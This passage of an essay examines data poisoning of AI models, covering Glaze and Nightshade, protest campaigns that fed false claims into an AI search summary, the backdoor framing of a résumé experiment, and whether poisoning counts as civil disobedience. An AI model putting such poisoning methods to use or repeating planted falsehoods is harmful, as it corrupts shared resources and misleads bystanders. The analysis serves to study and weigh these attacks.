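### Artists' tools and protest poisoning

Artists can use two tools, Glaze and Nightshade, to alter their pictures almost invisibly before posting them. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from copying an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to make a generator learn the wrong meaning of a word, for example by making pictures of dogs resemble cats to the model.

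Glaze and Nightshade have both worked in their makers' tests. Shawn Shan and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer than 100 Nightshade pictures could corrupt a large image generator's response to one prompt. But the same year, Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple steps such as upscaling a picture could defeat Glaze and similar protections. In 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented a method for detecting and removing Nightshade's changes. Artists can't update copies that others have already made, so a protection has to withstand methods that people invent later.

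Other tools protect people outside the arts. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* describes Silverer, a tool that lets people alter personal photographs to hinder deepfakes. Monash University developed it with the Australian Federal Police.

Protest campaigns have a broader target. According to Futurism, Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted training data. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers within months. Its members' posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to show users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

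As with the chatbots that repeated Pravda stories, the false answer may have come from search results rather than training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter their data, which makes commercial models hard to poison. Protesters who want to degrade models in general also face a harder task than someone planting a backdoor, because general damage seems to depend on what share of the data is poisoned.

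People who asked DuckDuckGo about the president got a false answer, so the campaign has already affected bystanders. TechRadar argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies could suffer more than the big AI companies, because their models often use narrower datasets and have fewer checks. This is plausible, but the article gives no measured cases.

### Attack or protest

The résumé experiment is technically a backdoor attack, with a rare trigger, a target label and a few altered records, but Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as non-adversarial because members pursue legitimate interests that differ from the platform's. The bound doesn't distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial groups, since it doesn't depend on why members act or whether their labels are true.

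One defence of poisoning is that artists who never agreed to supply training data have no obvious duty to keep their pictures useful for it. But this covers only their own work, and someone who plants false facts on a shared forum or in Wikipedia alters a resource that others rely on. Poisoning also probably breaches the terms of service that platform users have accepted, although few of them could have negotiated those terms. According to SoylentNews, US or UK computer misuse laws may apply as well.

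Defenders also argue that people have no other recourse, because a gig worker can't bargain with an algorithm and one person's data won't change it. The essay on SoylentNews compares poisoning to civil disobedience, which philosophers have defended when lawful practices cause serious injustice. But it also lists boycotts, strikes and lawsuits among the ways people already resist AI. A group that has these options needs to explain why they aren't enough, perhaps because a court case would end long after the company had trained its model.

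Civil disobedience is also usually open. John Rawls's influential definition requires it to be public, whereas poisoning works only if the developer can't pick out the poisoned data. A group could reply that it announces its campaign and hides only the details. Sabotage is a closer comparison, and the essay mentions hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls, which affected guests who had no part in the dispute.

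An action that harms bystanders can still be justified, because leaving the system alone also harms people. In the playlist study, 80% of recommendations went to 10% of artists before anyone intervened. The harm has to be in proportion to the aim. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured the harm from adding one real song to one's own playlist and found it small. The freelancers' dash is harder to defend, because clients would hire people without the skill they need, and real web developers would lose work.

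The most serious objection may be that powerful organisations can use the same methods. DFRLab says the pro-Kremlin Pravda network has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda, far more than most protest groups could write. Companies also try to influence AI answers about their products. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that, depending on one's perspective, the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign". Defenders of user groups can reply that platforms already have great power over what users see and do, and that banning these groups would leave that power unchecked. This argument supports groups of real people who alter their own data, but not a state that runs a network of websites.

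### What a fully resistant learner would ignore

A platform that tries to make its model immune to all coordinated changes can also stop it from learning useful patterns. Suppose the model ignores any pattern that appears in fewer than 1% of its 100,000 résumés. The 500 freelancers with the dash then have no effect, but if another 500 freelancers mention a new programming language, the model can't learn that they are developers. Similarly, a recommender that discounts sudden interest in an unknown song would block organised fans, but it would also hold back new artists whom people had discovered on their own.

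Differentially private training protects privacy by limiting each record's influence and adding noise to mask it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) found that this can also impede collective action. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that such training reduces accuracy most for groups with little data.

A learner that rejects every coordinated change to its data can also preserve its existing bias, because it would reject changes meant to correct that bias. *Test-Time Collective Action* describes earlier work in which members of a minority relabel their own data to make a classifier treat them more fairly.

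A narrower defence would be to check that separate people control the accounts. This would stop one organisation from posing as thousands of users but still let 500 real fans promote a song. It wouldn't stop 500 real freelancers from lying about their skills, so the platform would still have to check some of the labels.
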